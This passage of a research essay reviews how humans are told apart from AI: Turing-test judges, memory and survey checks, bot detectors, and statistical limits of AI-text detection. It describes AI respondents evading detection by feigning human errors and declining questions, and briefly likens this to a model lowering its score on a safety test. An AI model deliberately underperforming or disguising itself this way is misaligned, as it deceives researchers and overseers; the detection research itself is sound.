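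A second objection concerns the judges. Jones and Bergen argue that the test measures how well a player fits the judge's idea of what people are like, or how badly it fits the judge's idea of what AI is like. On this view, a rate of 73% may reflect only the judges' mistaken stereotype of people.

The stereotype contributes to the excess but can't produce it alone. As the first step of the argument showed, if both players behaved alike, any stereotype would lead judges to pick each of them equally often. The excess requires both a mistaken belief and a real difference between the players to which that belief applies. Miller and colleagues measured both for faces. The AI faces looked better proportioned, more familiar and less memorable than the real ones, and participants took all three as signs of a real person. On a standardised scale, these misread features pushed judgements the wrong way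 by 0.67, while features that people read correctly, such as symmetry, pushed them the right way by 0.37.

The evidence about which features mattered is less direct for conversation. Judges in the three-player test most often cited linguistic style as the reason for their verdicts, and the persona prompt specified that style in detail. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the models won by making mistakes the way a person would. That headline and Dolan's (2026), *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, are accurate if read as claims about how people perceive AI. A machine cannot literally be more human than people, because no distribution can be closer to the human distribution than that distribution itself.

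Jones and Bergen also object to the two-sided criterion because people differ from one another. If two people competed, judges might consistently prefer one because of their personality or way of writing. A real person who won 73% of such games would fail the two-sided test too. The third step of the argument therefore shows only that GPT-4.5 with its persona doesn't behave like a random member of the participant pool. It might still behave like some particular member.

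To find out, a tester would need each person's own pass rate against other people, over many games. The existing data don't include this, because each participant played only four games as the hidden human, all against machines. Even someone with a true rate of 50% would win at least three of four games 31% of the time. Jones and Bergen suggest a different comparison, in which the human players get the same instructions to act as an introverted 19-year-old. If the excess then disappeared, it would have come from the role rather than the model.

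The third objection is that the excess may be temporary, because judges could learn what the persona sounds like and the rate would fall. But if it fell from 73% to 50% while the machine stayed the same, the machine would still differ from people, and the earlier verdicts would still be evidence of that. The new judges would have stopped mistaking the difference for a sign of a human, but would not yet have learned to treat it as a sign of a machine. If they kept learning, the rate would drop below 50%, which would also be evidence of the difference.

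How quickly people learn to spot AI is uncertain. In the 2024 displaced test, readers became more accurate over 50 transcripts without feedback, but in the 2025 version they did not. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 36% to 58% when it could see its own earlier verdicts, but this was measured on only 50 transcripts. Zhao and colleagues found that frequent chatbot users were better at picking out GPT-5's answers, and that they relied on punctuation and typing errors while others still relied on length. Ivory and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which training with faces made people more suspicious but not more accurate. Such suspicion lowers the pass rates of both people and machines, so a fall in the machine's pass rate is evidence of learning only if the human rate does not also fall.

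In the three-player test, judges who typed nonsense or told the players to ignore their instructions were the most accurate, and those who asked about the weather or human experiences were the least. Jones and Bergen caution that the judges who tried unusual tactics may simply have been more skilful. Most judges made small talk, and the persona's short, casual replies suited it well.

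## Performing better than people can, and lowering performance to human rates

Turing considered the objection that an interrogator could identify a machine by giving it arithmetic problems, because its answers would be far too accurate. He replied that a machine built for the game would make deliberate mistakes. The sample dialogue in his paper contains one. Asked to add 34957 and 70764, the player pauses for about 30 seconds and answers 105621, which is 100 too low. Turing also thought that a man posing as a machine would be given away by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic.

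The objection is statistically sound, because a machine that does too well at a task differs from people just as one that does too badly does. The scores alone can show this difference, without a judge. When judges pick a machine as the human too often, however, the excess depends partly on the judges' mistaken beliefs. Turing's reply works only if the machine's mistakes also resemble people's.

### A test of memory

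Researchers who pay people to take part in online studies need to keep out automated participants. Websites have long blocked programs with CAPTCHAs, puzzles such as picking out the photographs that show a bus. These worked because people could solve them and programs couldn't, but AI models can now solve many of them.

*Are they human?* (Schug and Lake, 2026) includes serial recall, a task that machines do too well. A participant sees a list of items and then repeats it in order. People have limited working memory capacity, meaning they can hold only a little information in mind at once, so they forget items as the list gets longer. A language model can usually refer back to the whole list.

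Schug and Lake analysed the answers with cognitive modelling, which describes mathematically how people remember and forget items. The analysis distinguished online participants from language models, even when the models were explicitly told to mimic the limits of human working memory.

In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) gave ten memory tasks to 50 people and nine models. People could repeat an average of 6.88 digits without error, while every model could repeat 20. Telling the models to behave like participants in a psychology experiment made no difference on this task, and reminding them that human memory is limited brought only a few of them closer to the human level.

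Even a model trained to behave like people can outperform them. Centaur is a language model trained on more than 10 million choices made by participants in psychology experiments. O'Grady (2025) reported in *Science* that critics objected to the number of digits Centaur could recall and to its superhuman reaction times.

A program that can't solve a CAPTCHA lacks an ability that it can't gain just by being asked. But a program that can remember 20 digits can pass as human on a memory test by getting some of them wrong, much as a model might lower its score on a safety test. The memory test therefore works only until somebody makes the program's errors convincing. People can't improve their memory at will, but they can write the list down, so the test will also exclude honest participants who take notes.

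### Survey questions that people cannot answer

A question can also test for knowledge that few people have. Discover Magazine's *How To Identify An AI With A Single Question* describes an earlier project that looked for single questions that were easy for chatbots and hard for people, or the reverse. Survey researchers call the first kind "reverse shibboleths", meaning questions that the intended group, here people, should get wrong. Only members of the intended group can answer an ordinary shibboleth, such as a medical problem in a survey of doctors.

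In *How to Detect AI-assisted Interviews in Online Surveys*, Martherus, Podkul and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's Operator, an AI agent that uses a web browser, complete a survey 100 times. Three of the questions were reverse shibboleths. Operator answered two of them correctly every time. The third asked for a short program in the programming language Fortran. Operator wrote a correct program 97 times and claimed not to know Fortran the other three. It also passed all the attention checks, which are meant to catch careless people and simple bots. One asked whether the respondent had recently ridden a dinosaur to work.

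No people took the survey, so the study can't show how often these questions would flag a real person. It does include answers that look normal individually but not together. When asked for a ZIP code, Operator gave one of three famous ones, including 90210 in Beverly Hills, more than 80% of the time. A real respondent might give any of the three, but no ordinary sample of Americans would be so concentrated.

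Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, showed that general instructions to imitate human limits can defeat many of these questions. In each of 300 runs, his AI respondent, built on OpenAI's o4-mini, took on a new random persona with an age, education level, income and home state. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks. It declined 97.7% of the reverse shibboleths, and at most 14% of the personas attempted even one of the six.

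Westwood developed the instructions partly on questions of this type, so the 97.7% may not carry over to unfamiliar ones. The respondent did worse at hiding its knowledge of state capitals. It named 74.8% of them correctly, which Westwood considers unrealistically high for a typical person, and personas with postgraduate degrees named 95.5%.

The personas' near-perfect record on attention checks could also be a clue. Ten errors in 300 runs means that at most 3.3% of the personas failed a check. In a memory experiment reported in *Analyzing Repetition and Interference Effects in Memory-Constrained User Simulators* (Leong, Tomlin and Linzen, 2026), 40 of 241 people, or about 17%, failed at least one. The two studies used different checks, so the comparison is rough. A large sample in which almost nobody fails would be unusual, although passing every check is no reason to suspect any one respondent.

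A later study tested a detector made by Prolific, which recruits paid participants. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that the detector identified all 125 surveys completed by AI systems and flagged none of the 124 completed by people. Its actual false positive rate could still be as high as 2.4%. The AI surveys came from only five systems, 25 from each, so the results are weak evidence of how well the detector would identify other systems.

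The researchers then applied the detector to real survey data. It flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, few enough that all could be false alarms, and about 16% of 400 responses from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Andrew Gordon of Prolific, the lead author, attributes even the flagged Mechanical Turk responses to older, scripted bots rather than modern chatbots. The flagged responses showed poor comprehension and consistency, whereas three chatbots that took the same survey did better than people on nearly every measure.

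That inference is reasonable for the flagged responses, but the detector may have missed some chatbots. Westwood, who declined to collaborate on the study, told Retraction Watch that Prolific had a financial stake in the result and that outsiders couldn't verify it because the company hadn't given them access to the detector.

### Equal averages, different patterns

Testers can still detect a machine that matches the average human score if they look at which questions it gets wrong. Suppose people get 80% of a 20-question test right, and a machine answers each question wrongly with a probability of 20%. Both average 16 right answers. But suppose also that people miss 5% of the ten easy questions and 35% of the ten hard ones. On average, people then make three more mistakes on the hard questions than on the easy ones, while the machine makes about the same number on both.

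A tester who used only the total score would have an AUROC of about 0.5, but one who subtracted the number of mistakes on easy questions from the number on hard ones would have an AUROC of about 0.89. The second tester would need a sample of people to learn which questions people find hard.

An average can also hide differences in how answers to a single question are distributed. Westwood gave his AI respondent a question from an earlier survey experiment. On a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 100 (strongly favour), its answers averaged 57, while those of the original participants averaged 50. The middle option, neither favouring nor opposing, was chosen by 22.8% of the people but only 0.7% of the AI personas. The total variation distance between the two sets of answers across all five options is about 0.30, so the best rule for guessing whether a single answer came from a person or the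 AI would be right about 65% of the time. Lowering the AI's average to 50 would not correct its shortage of middle answers.

In *Process Matters More Than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026) compared scores with patterns of behaviour on 30 short tasks, mostly from cognitive psychology. They analysed data from 97 people and 150 AI agent runs, 50 each from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer models have since overtaken all three.

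On 13 of the tasks, the agents' scores did not differ significantly from people's. This doesn't prove that the scores had the same distribution, but the median difference between the averages was small, at 0.08 standard deviations. For each task, the researchers trained a random forest to tell people from agents. Its mean AUROC on these 13 tasks was 0.55 with only the score and 0.88 with features of the process.

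A process feature describes how a participant went about the task. In a gambling task with four decks of cards, one such feature is how often the participant stays with a deck after winning. In a recall task, it might be how often the participant swaps two items. On two image CAPTCHAs, people and agents did equally well but clicked on the images in different orders. These features had a much smaller advantage on the 17 tasks where the scores differed, with a mean AUROC of 0.87 compared with 0.80 for the score alone.

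Some of the 0.88 may reflect how the agents took the tests. They received screenshots and returned written commands, which another program converted into clicks. In a task about remembering the positions of coloured squares, the agents' prompt refers to two images, the squares and the empty canvas, so an agent could apparently look at the squares while answering, whereas people had to rely on memory. In another task, participants uncovered numbered tiles before choosing the row with the higher values. People were warned that they would lose points for each tile they uncovered, but the agents' prompt doesn't mention a penalty.

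A website that wants to block agents can use such differences whatever their cause, but the differences are weaker evidence that people and models think differently. Three of the study's four authors work at Proof of Human, a company that presumably has a commercial interest in such methods.

### Training on human behaviour

Rmus and colleagues also tested whether training could make the process look human. They used three tasks that can be presented as text: the gambling task, the tile task, and a card-sorting task with a hidden rule that changes without warning. They trained a classifier to distinguish people from models that had no special training. It classified 7.6% of GPT-5's runs as human, and none of Gemini's or Claude's.

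The researchers trained five open models, ranging from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, in two ways. The first method trained a model to predict the choice a person made at each step. The second added a penalty whenever the average of a process feature differed from the human average. The table gives the share of runs accepted as human, averaged over the five models.

| Model | Same task, main features | Same task, features left out of training | Different task |
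|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 44% | 43% | Not applicable |
| Trained on individual choices | 42% | 34% | 17% |
| Trained on process features | 66% | 39% | 20% |

Training on process features helped a lot when the classifier used the same features. Most of that advantage disappeared when the classifier used other features of the same task, and almost all of it on a different task. Centaur, which was trained on more than 160 experiments, did about equally well on both sets of features in the first two columns.

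These rates should be compared with the rate at which real people pass. The classifier had an AUROC of 0.89. If its scores followed bell curves of equal width, a cut-off halfway between the two averages would accept about 81% of real people. The largest model trained on process features passed 90.5% of the time, which may be more often than people would. But its feature averages were the furthest from people's of the five models, at 0.40 standard deviations, compared with 0.06 to 0.23 for the smaller models. It may therefore have passed so often because it exaggerated whatever separates people from untrained models. GPT-4.5 showed a similar excess with human judges.

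The training method penalizes only differences in averages, so a model could match the human average for every feature and still have too narrow a spread, or combine features in ways that people don't.

Wang and colleagues found similarly poor transfer without any training. When they showed GPT-5.4 five people's complete answers to a memory task, including the mistakes, its scores on that task moved closer to people's. Answers from a different test of working memory hardly helped, even though they also contained many human errors.

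The obvious response for a tester is to keep changing the tasks, and Rmus and colleagues suggest generating new ones automatically. Each new task would need its own sample of people, since a tester can't recognise an inhuman pattern without knowing the human one. The results also come from models trained on one task at a time, so they don't establish how a model trained on hundreds of tasks and many process features would perform on a new one.

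### Forgetting and misremembering

Memory errors show how a model can have a human-like score for the wrong reasons. Wang and colleagues compared people and models using the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that scores would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. This is stricter than comparing averages because it also accounts for the spread of scores. They brought several models closer to people on this measure by having the models answer from a short summary of what they had seen.

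In the digit task, 87% of the wrong answers from models that had been reminded of human limits had the right number of digits, compared with 55% of people's wrong answers. These models typically repeated the whole list with one or two digits changed in the middle. Models that worked from a summary often gave only the beginning of the list.

People's mistakes also came in longer runs than those of the reminded models. After one wrong digit, people got the next one wrong 71% of the time, the reminded models 56%, and the models that used a summary 94%, as one would expect if the summary models left off the end of the list.

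The length of a single wrong answer is only a modest clue to whether a model or a person gave it. A tester who attributed wrong answers of the correct length to a model and the rest to a person would be right about 66% of the time if wrong answers from models and people were equally common. With ten wrong answers from the same participant, accuracy would rise to about 88% if the errors were independent. They probably aren't, because some people are more likely than others to lose track of a list's length, so the real gain would be smaller.

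Leong and colleagues extended the comparison to facts. They had 201 people listen to short passages about invented things, such as a fruit called the mirelon, and then answer multiple-choice questions in which any number of options could be true. People answered 46.7% of the questions exactly right. Restating each fact once raised accuracy by 10.6 percentage points, and adding a passage about a similar thing lowered it by 5.2 points.

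Some of the 27 models tested could match all three figures when their memory was limited. One successful method extracted a list of facts from the passage and deleted some at random. But no model matched people on which questions were hard. People agreed closely on this, with a correlation of 0.88 between question difficulty for those who heard each fact once and for those who heard it twice.

The models' errors were mostly failures to select true statements, while people also selected false ones. After hearing about a second, similar fruit, for example, people chose false statements 14.4% of the time, up from 10.9%. The typical model chose no more false statements than before but missed more true ones. The smallest models made errors closer to people's. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because people listened while the models read transcripts, so some of the human errors may have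 come from mishearing unfamiliar names.

Other memory experiments have found more resemblance between models and people. *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (2025) examined several known effects, including false memories, in which people who study a list of related words later "remember" a related word that wasn't on it. It reports that the models were more accurate than people and less affected by interference, but that their errors followed a similar pattern. Both findings can be right, because two sources may show the same effects and still differ in how strong the effects are or which items cause them, and one such difference is enough for a two-sample test to distinguish them.

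### People with unusual abilities

False alarms from a detector that looks for superhuman performance fall on the people who perform best. A memory test, for example, will tend to flag people who have very good memories or take notes. A second memory test would probably flag the same people, so requiring two flags before excluding anyone would protect them less than if false alarms were random.

Excluding them also distorts the research. If memory scores follow a bell curve and a study drops the top 5% of people, the remaining average is about 0.11 standard deviations too low, and the remaining scores vary about 10% too little. That may not matter in a poll about politics, but it would in a study of how memory changes with age.

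Reverse shibboleths have the same problem, as Martherus and colleagues acknowledge. A retired engineer may well know Fortran. One of Westwood's questions asked for a translation into Mandarin, which would flag Mandarin speakers, whom researchers may be especially anxious not to lose. A tester can reduce this risk by asking about several unrelated skills and flagging only respondents who have nearly all of them.

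Hardly anyone can repeat 20 digits after seeing them once, so a memory test with that cut-off would exclude very few people and still catch a model that doesn't try to hide its memory. But a model that does try could remember 15 digits and still pass. A lower cut-off forces the model to imitate ordinary people more closely, but it also excludes more people with good memories.

Participants who learn how the test works can avoid exclusion by making a few mistakes on purpose, as Turing proposed for his machine. The researcher then keeps a real person in the sample but records a false memory score.

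## Detecting AI-written text

A detector of AI-written text tests the null hypothesis that a person wrote the text. For a single document, this means testing whether it came from P, the distribution of human texts of the relevant kind, or from Q, the distribution of machine texts.

For a corpus, such as all the reviews submitted to a conference, the null hypothesis is that every text came from P. The usual alternative is that a share α of the texts came from Q and the rest from P, which gives the mixture (1 − α)P + αQ. The total variation distance (TV) between this mixture and P is α times the TV between P and Q. If the TV between P and Q is 0.9 and a model wrote 10% of the texts, the TV between the mixture and P is only 0.09. A corpus test therefore has to detect a smaller difference than a test on a single text, but it has many more observations.

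### A ceiling on AUROC

In 2023, a theoretical result seemed to show that detection would eventually fail. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, derived a ceiling on the AUROC of any detector, however good. In outline:

1. At any cut-off, the detector flags some set of texts. By the definition of TV, a machine text's probability of being in that set exceeds a human text's by at most TV. The true positive rate is therefore at most the false positive rate plus TV.
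2. The true positive rate also cannot exceed 1. On a graph of the true positive rate against the false positive rate, the highest possible curve starts at a height of TV, rises at 45 degrees, and levels off at 1 once the false positive rate reaches 1 − TV.
3. AUROC is the area under the curve. The area above the highest possible curve is a triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV, so its size is (1 − TV)²/2.

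Subtracting the triangle from the whole square gives

AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)²/2 = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

A detector's AUROC can be at most 0.595 when the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text is 0.1, and at most 0.875 when it is 0.5. The limit is stricter when false positives must be rare, because the true positive rate can exceed the false positive rate by no more than the TV. To catch 90% of machine texts while flagging only 1% of human ones, the TV must be at least 0.89, where the maximum AUROC is already 0.994.

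The best possible detector often has an AUROC below the ceiling. In the earlier example of chat replies, where people's replies were more often short and the machine's more often long, TV was 0.3, so the ceiling is 0.755. The best possible detector ranks these replies by length and has an AUROC of 0.695. In general, the best detector's AUROC lies between (1 + TV)/2 and the ceiling.

Sadasivan and colleagues argued that as language models improve, Q will move closer to P and the ceiling will fall.

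### More text from the same source

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that the ceiling applies to one observation at a time. Someone who wants to know whether a social media account is a bot can read hundreds of its posts. If the posts are independent and all come from one source, the relevant distance is between whole collections of posts. That distance approaches 1 as the collection grows, unless P and Q are identical.

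Suppose that 45% of human sentences and 55% of machine sentences contain some feature, such as a comma. The total variation distance (TV) for one sentence is then 0.1. A detector that counts the sentences with the feature becomes more accurate as the number of sentences grows.

| Independent sentences | TV | Best AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| 25 | 0.38 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
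| 400 | 0.96 | 0.998 |

Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that the number of samples needed for a given AUROC grows in proportion to 1/TV², where TV is the total variation distance between human and AI text, so halving the distance quadruples the number. That holds for faint differences, but some differences take fewer samples to detect. If a model used a certain phrase in 10% of its sentences and people never used it, the TV would be 0.1 for one sentence but 0.93 for 25 sentences.

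In their experiments, the AUROC of ready-made detectors rose from around 0.5 to around 0.9 as passages got longer. A simple classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 with one passage to 0.97 with two from the same source. The classifier's gain is suspiciously large, because if the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a second independent passage should raise an AUROC of 0.73 only to about 0.81. The researchers made the pairs from a limited set of passages, so some passages may have appeared in both training and test pairs.

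### Unknown distances and dependent sentences

Both arguments depend on the distance between human and machine text, which nobody can calculate directly because there are too many possible texts. As a proxy, Sadasivan and colleagues sorted a language model's vocabulary into five groups, replaced every word or word fragment with its group, and compared how often sequences of groups occurred in human web pages and in the output of four sizes of GPT-2, a model from 2019. This measure of distance shrank as the models got larger.

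However, merging words into groups can only hide differences, so the texts themselves may be far apart even when the distance between the grouped sequences is small. The proxy therefore can't show that detection is impossible, and neither can a detector's poor performance. Good performance is more informative, because the ceiling on AUROC also implies a minimum TV. For example, an AUROC of 0.95 is possible only if TV is at least 0.68.

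The reply's main assumption is that the sentences in a text are independent, but they share an author, a topic and often a prompt. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their result to texts made up of separate groups of related sentences. They find that detection remains possible but needs more sentences when the sentences depend more strongly on each other.

That conclusion is safe if the dependence fades, for example when the writer moves to a new topic, but an author's habits persist throughout a text. Suppose the presence of the feature in the table has a correlation of 0.1 between any two sentences by the same author, however far apart. A count over n sentences then carries as much information as n/(1 + 0.1(n − 1)) independent sentences, which is never more than 10. With 100 sentences, the AUROC would be about 0.67 instead of 0.92, and more sentences would hardly raise it.

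A long text shows its author's habits precisely, but if some people have the same habits as the machine, those habits aren't enough to determine whether a person or the machine wrote it. A collection of texts by many authors avoids this problem because each author adds a new observation.

### Likelihood ratios

The most powerful test for a single document x uses the likelihood ratio Q(x)/P(x), but neither probability is available. Q(x), the probability that an AI system would write x, depends on the model and the prompt, and nobody has a formula for P(x), the probability that a person would write it. Many detectors therefore use a language model as a stand-in and measure how closely the text matches that model's predictions.

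Fast-DetectGPT, a widely used method of this kind, scores each token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 50% to "results", 30% to "findings" and 20% to "data". The average log probability of a word sampled from the model is then −1.03. "Results" has a log probability of −0.69, which is 0.34 above that average, and "data" has one of −1.61, which is 0.58 below it. The detector adds up these differences over the whole text and divides by the standard deviation that sampling from the model would produce. Machine texts tend to score higher because their word choices follow the model's probabilities more closely.

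The method scores a text without access to the prompt that produced it. *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection* (Wang, Rushing and colleagues, 2026) compared texts in which a model only continued a human opening with texts in which it also followed an instruction. Fast-DetectGPT and several other leading methods did much worse on the second kind, because the machine texts' scores were closer to the human ones. Most real uses of chatbots involve instructions, so results from simple continuations exaggerate how well these detectors work in practice. The paper proposes instead measuring how sharply a model's uncertainty about the next word rises and falls along the text, which worked better on instructed texts.

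### Kernel tests with several machine sources

A test based on maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) needs only a kernel to measure how similar texts are, not their probabilities under P or Q. A tester can train a neural network to provide the kernel by maximising the discrepancy between human and machine texts relative to its standard deviation.

In *Detecting Machine-Generated Texts by Multi-Population Aware Optimization for Maximum Mean Discrepancy*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024) found that this training becomes unstable when the machine texts come from several models. The discrepancy combines the similarity among human texts, the similarity among machine texts, and the similarity between the two. Training optimizes for similarity among all machine texts, which is hard to achieve when different models have different styles. This also disturbs the similarities among human texts. As a result,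 the discrepancy varies more from sample to sample, and the test loses power.

They solve this by leaving the similarity among machine texts out of the training objective. The kernel still has to group human texts together and separate them from machine texts, but it can place one model's texts far from another's. The final test uses all three parts again, and a permutation test gives the p-value. The researchers report better detection than earlier methods on text from ChatGPT and models of the GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-Neo families, all of which are now old. The test assumes independent observations, so applying it to the sentences of one paragraph brings back the problem of shared habits.

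### Estimating the machine-written share of a corpus

The method of *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, described in the first section, estimates α from samples of human and machine text without classifying any document. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) uses the same method and explains that the estimate of α is the value that makes the observed words most probable under the mixture (1 − α)P + αQ.

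Suppose α is estimated from a single word, "meticulous", which appears in 2% of human reviews, 20% of machine reviews and 5% of the reviews in a new collection. The estimate is then (5 − 2)/(20 − 2), or about 17%. With 1,000 reviews in the collection, the margin of error is about 7.5 percentage points, and with 10,000 it is about 2.4. Using many words narrows the margin further.

The word "meticulous" would be a poor detector for single reviews. If α is 17%, only two thirds of the reviews that contain it are machine-written, and 14% of the reviews without it are machine-written too.

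The estimate is accurate only if the two reference samples are representative. If people now use "meticulous" in 3% of their reviews instead of 2%, the true share is about 12%, and a tester who uses the old figure will overestimate it. A reference sample from the wrong model, or from the right model with unusual prompts, can bias the estimate in either direction. Larger collections reduce the margin of error but not this bias.

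Sharma and colleagues also apply the method to single documents. They estimate α for each paper and review at ICLR, a machine learning conference, and treat a document as AI-assisted if its α exceeds 15%. In the latest year they studied, 26.7% of reviews and 3.3% of papers exceeded this cut-off. Using a cut-off makes the method an ordinary detector, whose false positive rate has to be measured separately. The estimated α of a short review can also be far off by chance, because it is based on few words.

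### Guarantees about errors

Several 2026 papers offer detectors with a mathematical guarantee about some kind of error. The guarantees protect different people and rest on different assumptions.

**P-values from human texts.** In *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compare a text's score with those of human texts in the same category, using the ranking method described in the section on human base rates. They collected more than 370,000 human texts from before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, in eight categories such as news, medicine, legislation and user reviews. If the user chooses a category, the detector reports the p-value for that category. Otherwise, it reports the largest of the eight p-values, which makes false positives rarer but also reduces power.

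At a significance level of 1%, the detector wrongly flagged between 0% and 2.7% of new human texts, depending on the category. The reported rates are all multiples of 1/150, which suggests that each category had about 150 test texts. With so few texts, chance could explain why the highest rate was above 1%. The detector caught between 83% and 99% of machine texts.

Zhou and colleagues then tested the detector on RAID, a separate benchmark, with 2,000 human texts and 2,000 by GPT-4. At the 1% level, it flagged 0.7% of the human texts but caught only 45% of the machine texts. At the 5% level, the figures were 5.0% and 78%. The guarantee covers only false positives, and the detection rate fell on RAID.

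The guarantee assumes that the new text's author writes like the authors in the reference sample. The categories are defined by subject and genre, not by writer, and none consists of student essays.

**False discovery control through rewriting.** A p-value threshold limits the share of human texts that a detector flags, but the share of flags that are wrong also depends on how common machine-written text is. *A Distribution-Free Framework for Rewrite-Based Human-text Detection via Knockoff Filtering* (Liu, 2026) instead takes machine authorship as the null hypothesis, so a "discovery" is a text that the procedure accepts as human. The procedure limits the expected share of accepted texts that are really machine-written.

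The procedure has a language model rewrite each text, then subtracts the rewrite's score from the original's. If a machine wrote the original, the two versions should be alike, so the difference is equally likely to be positive or negative. Rewriting a human text moves it towards machine style, which makes the difference positive. The number of texts with large negative differences is therefore an estimate of the number of machine texts with large positive ones.

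For example, suppose 200 texts have a difference above 2 and 19 have a difference below −2. The procedure adds one to the 19 for safety and divides by 200, which gives 10%. If the user allows 10%, the procedure can accept the 200 texts as human.

The guarantee requires the differences for machine texts to be symmetric around zero, and Liu acknowledges that no real rewriter achieves this exactly. With the most successful of the three scores, only about 30% of these differences were positive. This imbalance happened to make the procedure stricter than necessary, so at a target of 20%, only 16% to 17% of the accepted texts were machine-written. An imbalance in the other direction would have broken the guarantee, and with another score, the share of machine-written texts slightly exceeded the target on text from two GPT models.

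Reversing the hypotheses also changes who the guarantee protects. With the most successful score, the procedure accepted between 83% and 94% of human texts at the 20% target. A school that treated every text the procedure did not accept as machine-written would accuse between 6% and 17% of its honest students, and the guarantee does not limit this error. The procedure suits someone who wants a clean collection of human writing, for instance to train a model.

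**Partly altered text.** People often edit what a machine writes. *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (Li, Chakraborty and Tewari, 2026) models this by assuming that each token has probability ε of coming from a source other than the machine. It then finds the exact value of ε at which detection becomes impossible.

Suppose some kind of human writer, in every context, chooses each possible next token at least 80% as often as the machine does. Replacing 20% of the machine's tokens in the right way would then reproduce that writer's distribution exactly, and no detector could distinguish the two, even with unlimited text. If no human writer is that close to the machine, then with this much editing there is still a detector whose false positive and false negative rates both approach zero as the text gets longer. This makes the earlier problem of shared habits precise,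 because the limit on detection depends on the human writer most like the machine, not the average one.

The result assumes that the next token depends only on a fixed number of preceding ones, and that the tester is looking for one particular model. The ideal detector also requires knowing the range of human writers and the amount of editing, and in practice the tester knows neither.

The theory suggests a simple improvement to existing detectors, which is to limit how low any token's score can go. Many detectors average a score over all tokens, so a few edited words can outweigh the rest. If 95 tokens score 0.1 and five edited ones score −3, the average is −0.055, which indicates a human author. If the detector raises every score below −0.5 to −0.5, the average becomes 0.07, which indicates a machine. Li and colleagues replaced 20% of machine-written passages with human text and set each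 detector's false positive rate at about 5%. Limiting low scores raised the average detection rate of all seven detectors they tried, in one case by 27 percentage points. However, it also discards some real evidence of human authorship.

### Imitating social media users

The ceiling on AUROC would matter in practice if models could match human writing closely enough. *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* tested how closely nine open models could match it. The models replied to real messages on X, Bluesky and Reddit in the style of particular users. Eight had 4 to 8 billion parameters, and the ninth had 70 billion.

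The researchers tried five set-ups, each adding something to the one before:

1. a plain request for a short reply
2. a description of the user's personality and interests
3. ten of the user's earlier replies as examples
4. relevant earlier posts by the user
5. further training on the platform's data

When the models had only the description, the classifier was right at least 85% of the time for every model on every platform. The description made little difference and sometimes made the replies easier to detect. The examples lowered the classifier's accuracy by about 2 to 6 percentage points, and the earlier posts lowered it by another 2 to 10. Further training helped some models and made others more detectable. With the most effective methods, the classifier was still right 70% to 80% of the time.

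Two results suggest that better models do not necessarily write more like humans. The 70-billion-parameter model was no harder to detect than the small ones. Models trained to follow instructions were easier to detect than the versions without that training, although it makes a model more useful. Emotional tone was among the most persistent differences from human writing, and the toxicity of replies remained a useful clue on X and Reddit after the other improvements.

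An accuracy of 75% on single replies implies a TV of at least 0.5, and several replies from one account would give a detector more evidence. But the classifier had trained on replies from the same models and set-ups, which a detector in real use might never have seen. Differences in topic may also have helped it, because the human messages were a random sample and did not answer the same posts as the machine's. Today's leading models are far more capable than the nine in the study, and might be easier or harder to detect.

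### False positives by type of writer

Early detectors were known for wrongly flagging the work of people who write in a second language. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes a 2023 experiment in which seven popular detectors wrongly flagged more than half of a set of essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, but hardly any essays by American eighth-graders. The flagged essays used more predictable words. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the detectors flagged far fewer of them.

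The best commercial detectors now appear to do much better. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran GPTZero on the essays in nearly 7,500 applications submitted to an American master's programme between 2020 and 2025. GPTZero flagged virtually no essays from the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT could have had much influence. They found no higher false positive rate for international applicants or for people who had taken an English test. The essays were private, so GPTZero is unlikely to have trained on them, which makes this a fairer check than a public benchmark.

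By 2025, GPTZero identified at least one AI-written essay from 56% of applicants, even though the programme banned AI. The share was 69% among international applicants and 39% among domestic ones. Given the earlier results, this gap probably reflects a real difference in AI use. These figures do not show how many AI-written essays the detector missed.

Free detectors vary far more. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) tested 13 public detectors on academic manuscripts by non-native speakers from an editing company's records. The table shows how often six of the detectors flagged manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, before and after editing by a native speaker.

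| Detector | Original flagged | Edited version flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| DiVeye | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The same human edits made some detectors more likely to flag a text as AI-written and others less likely, so the detectors respond to style as well as to authorship. A false-positive rate of 100% may mean only that the standard cut-off is wrong for academic prose, and a cut-off set from human manuscripts could correct it. Because all the manuscripts were written by humans, a detector that never flagged anything would have had a perfect score.

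There is little evidence on other groups. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) notes anecdotal reports that people and detectors mistake autistic people's writing for AI. It also cites Turnitin's claim that its detector's false positive rate differs between native and non-native writers only for texts under 300 words. The claim is plausible because short texts give any detector less evidence, but it comes from the company that sells the detector.

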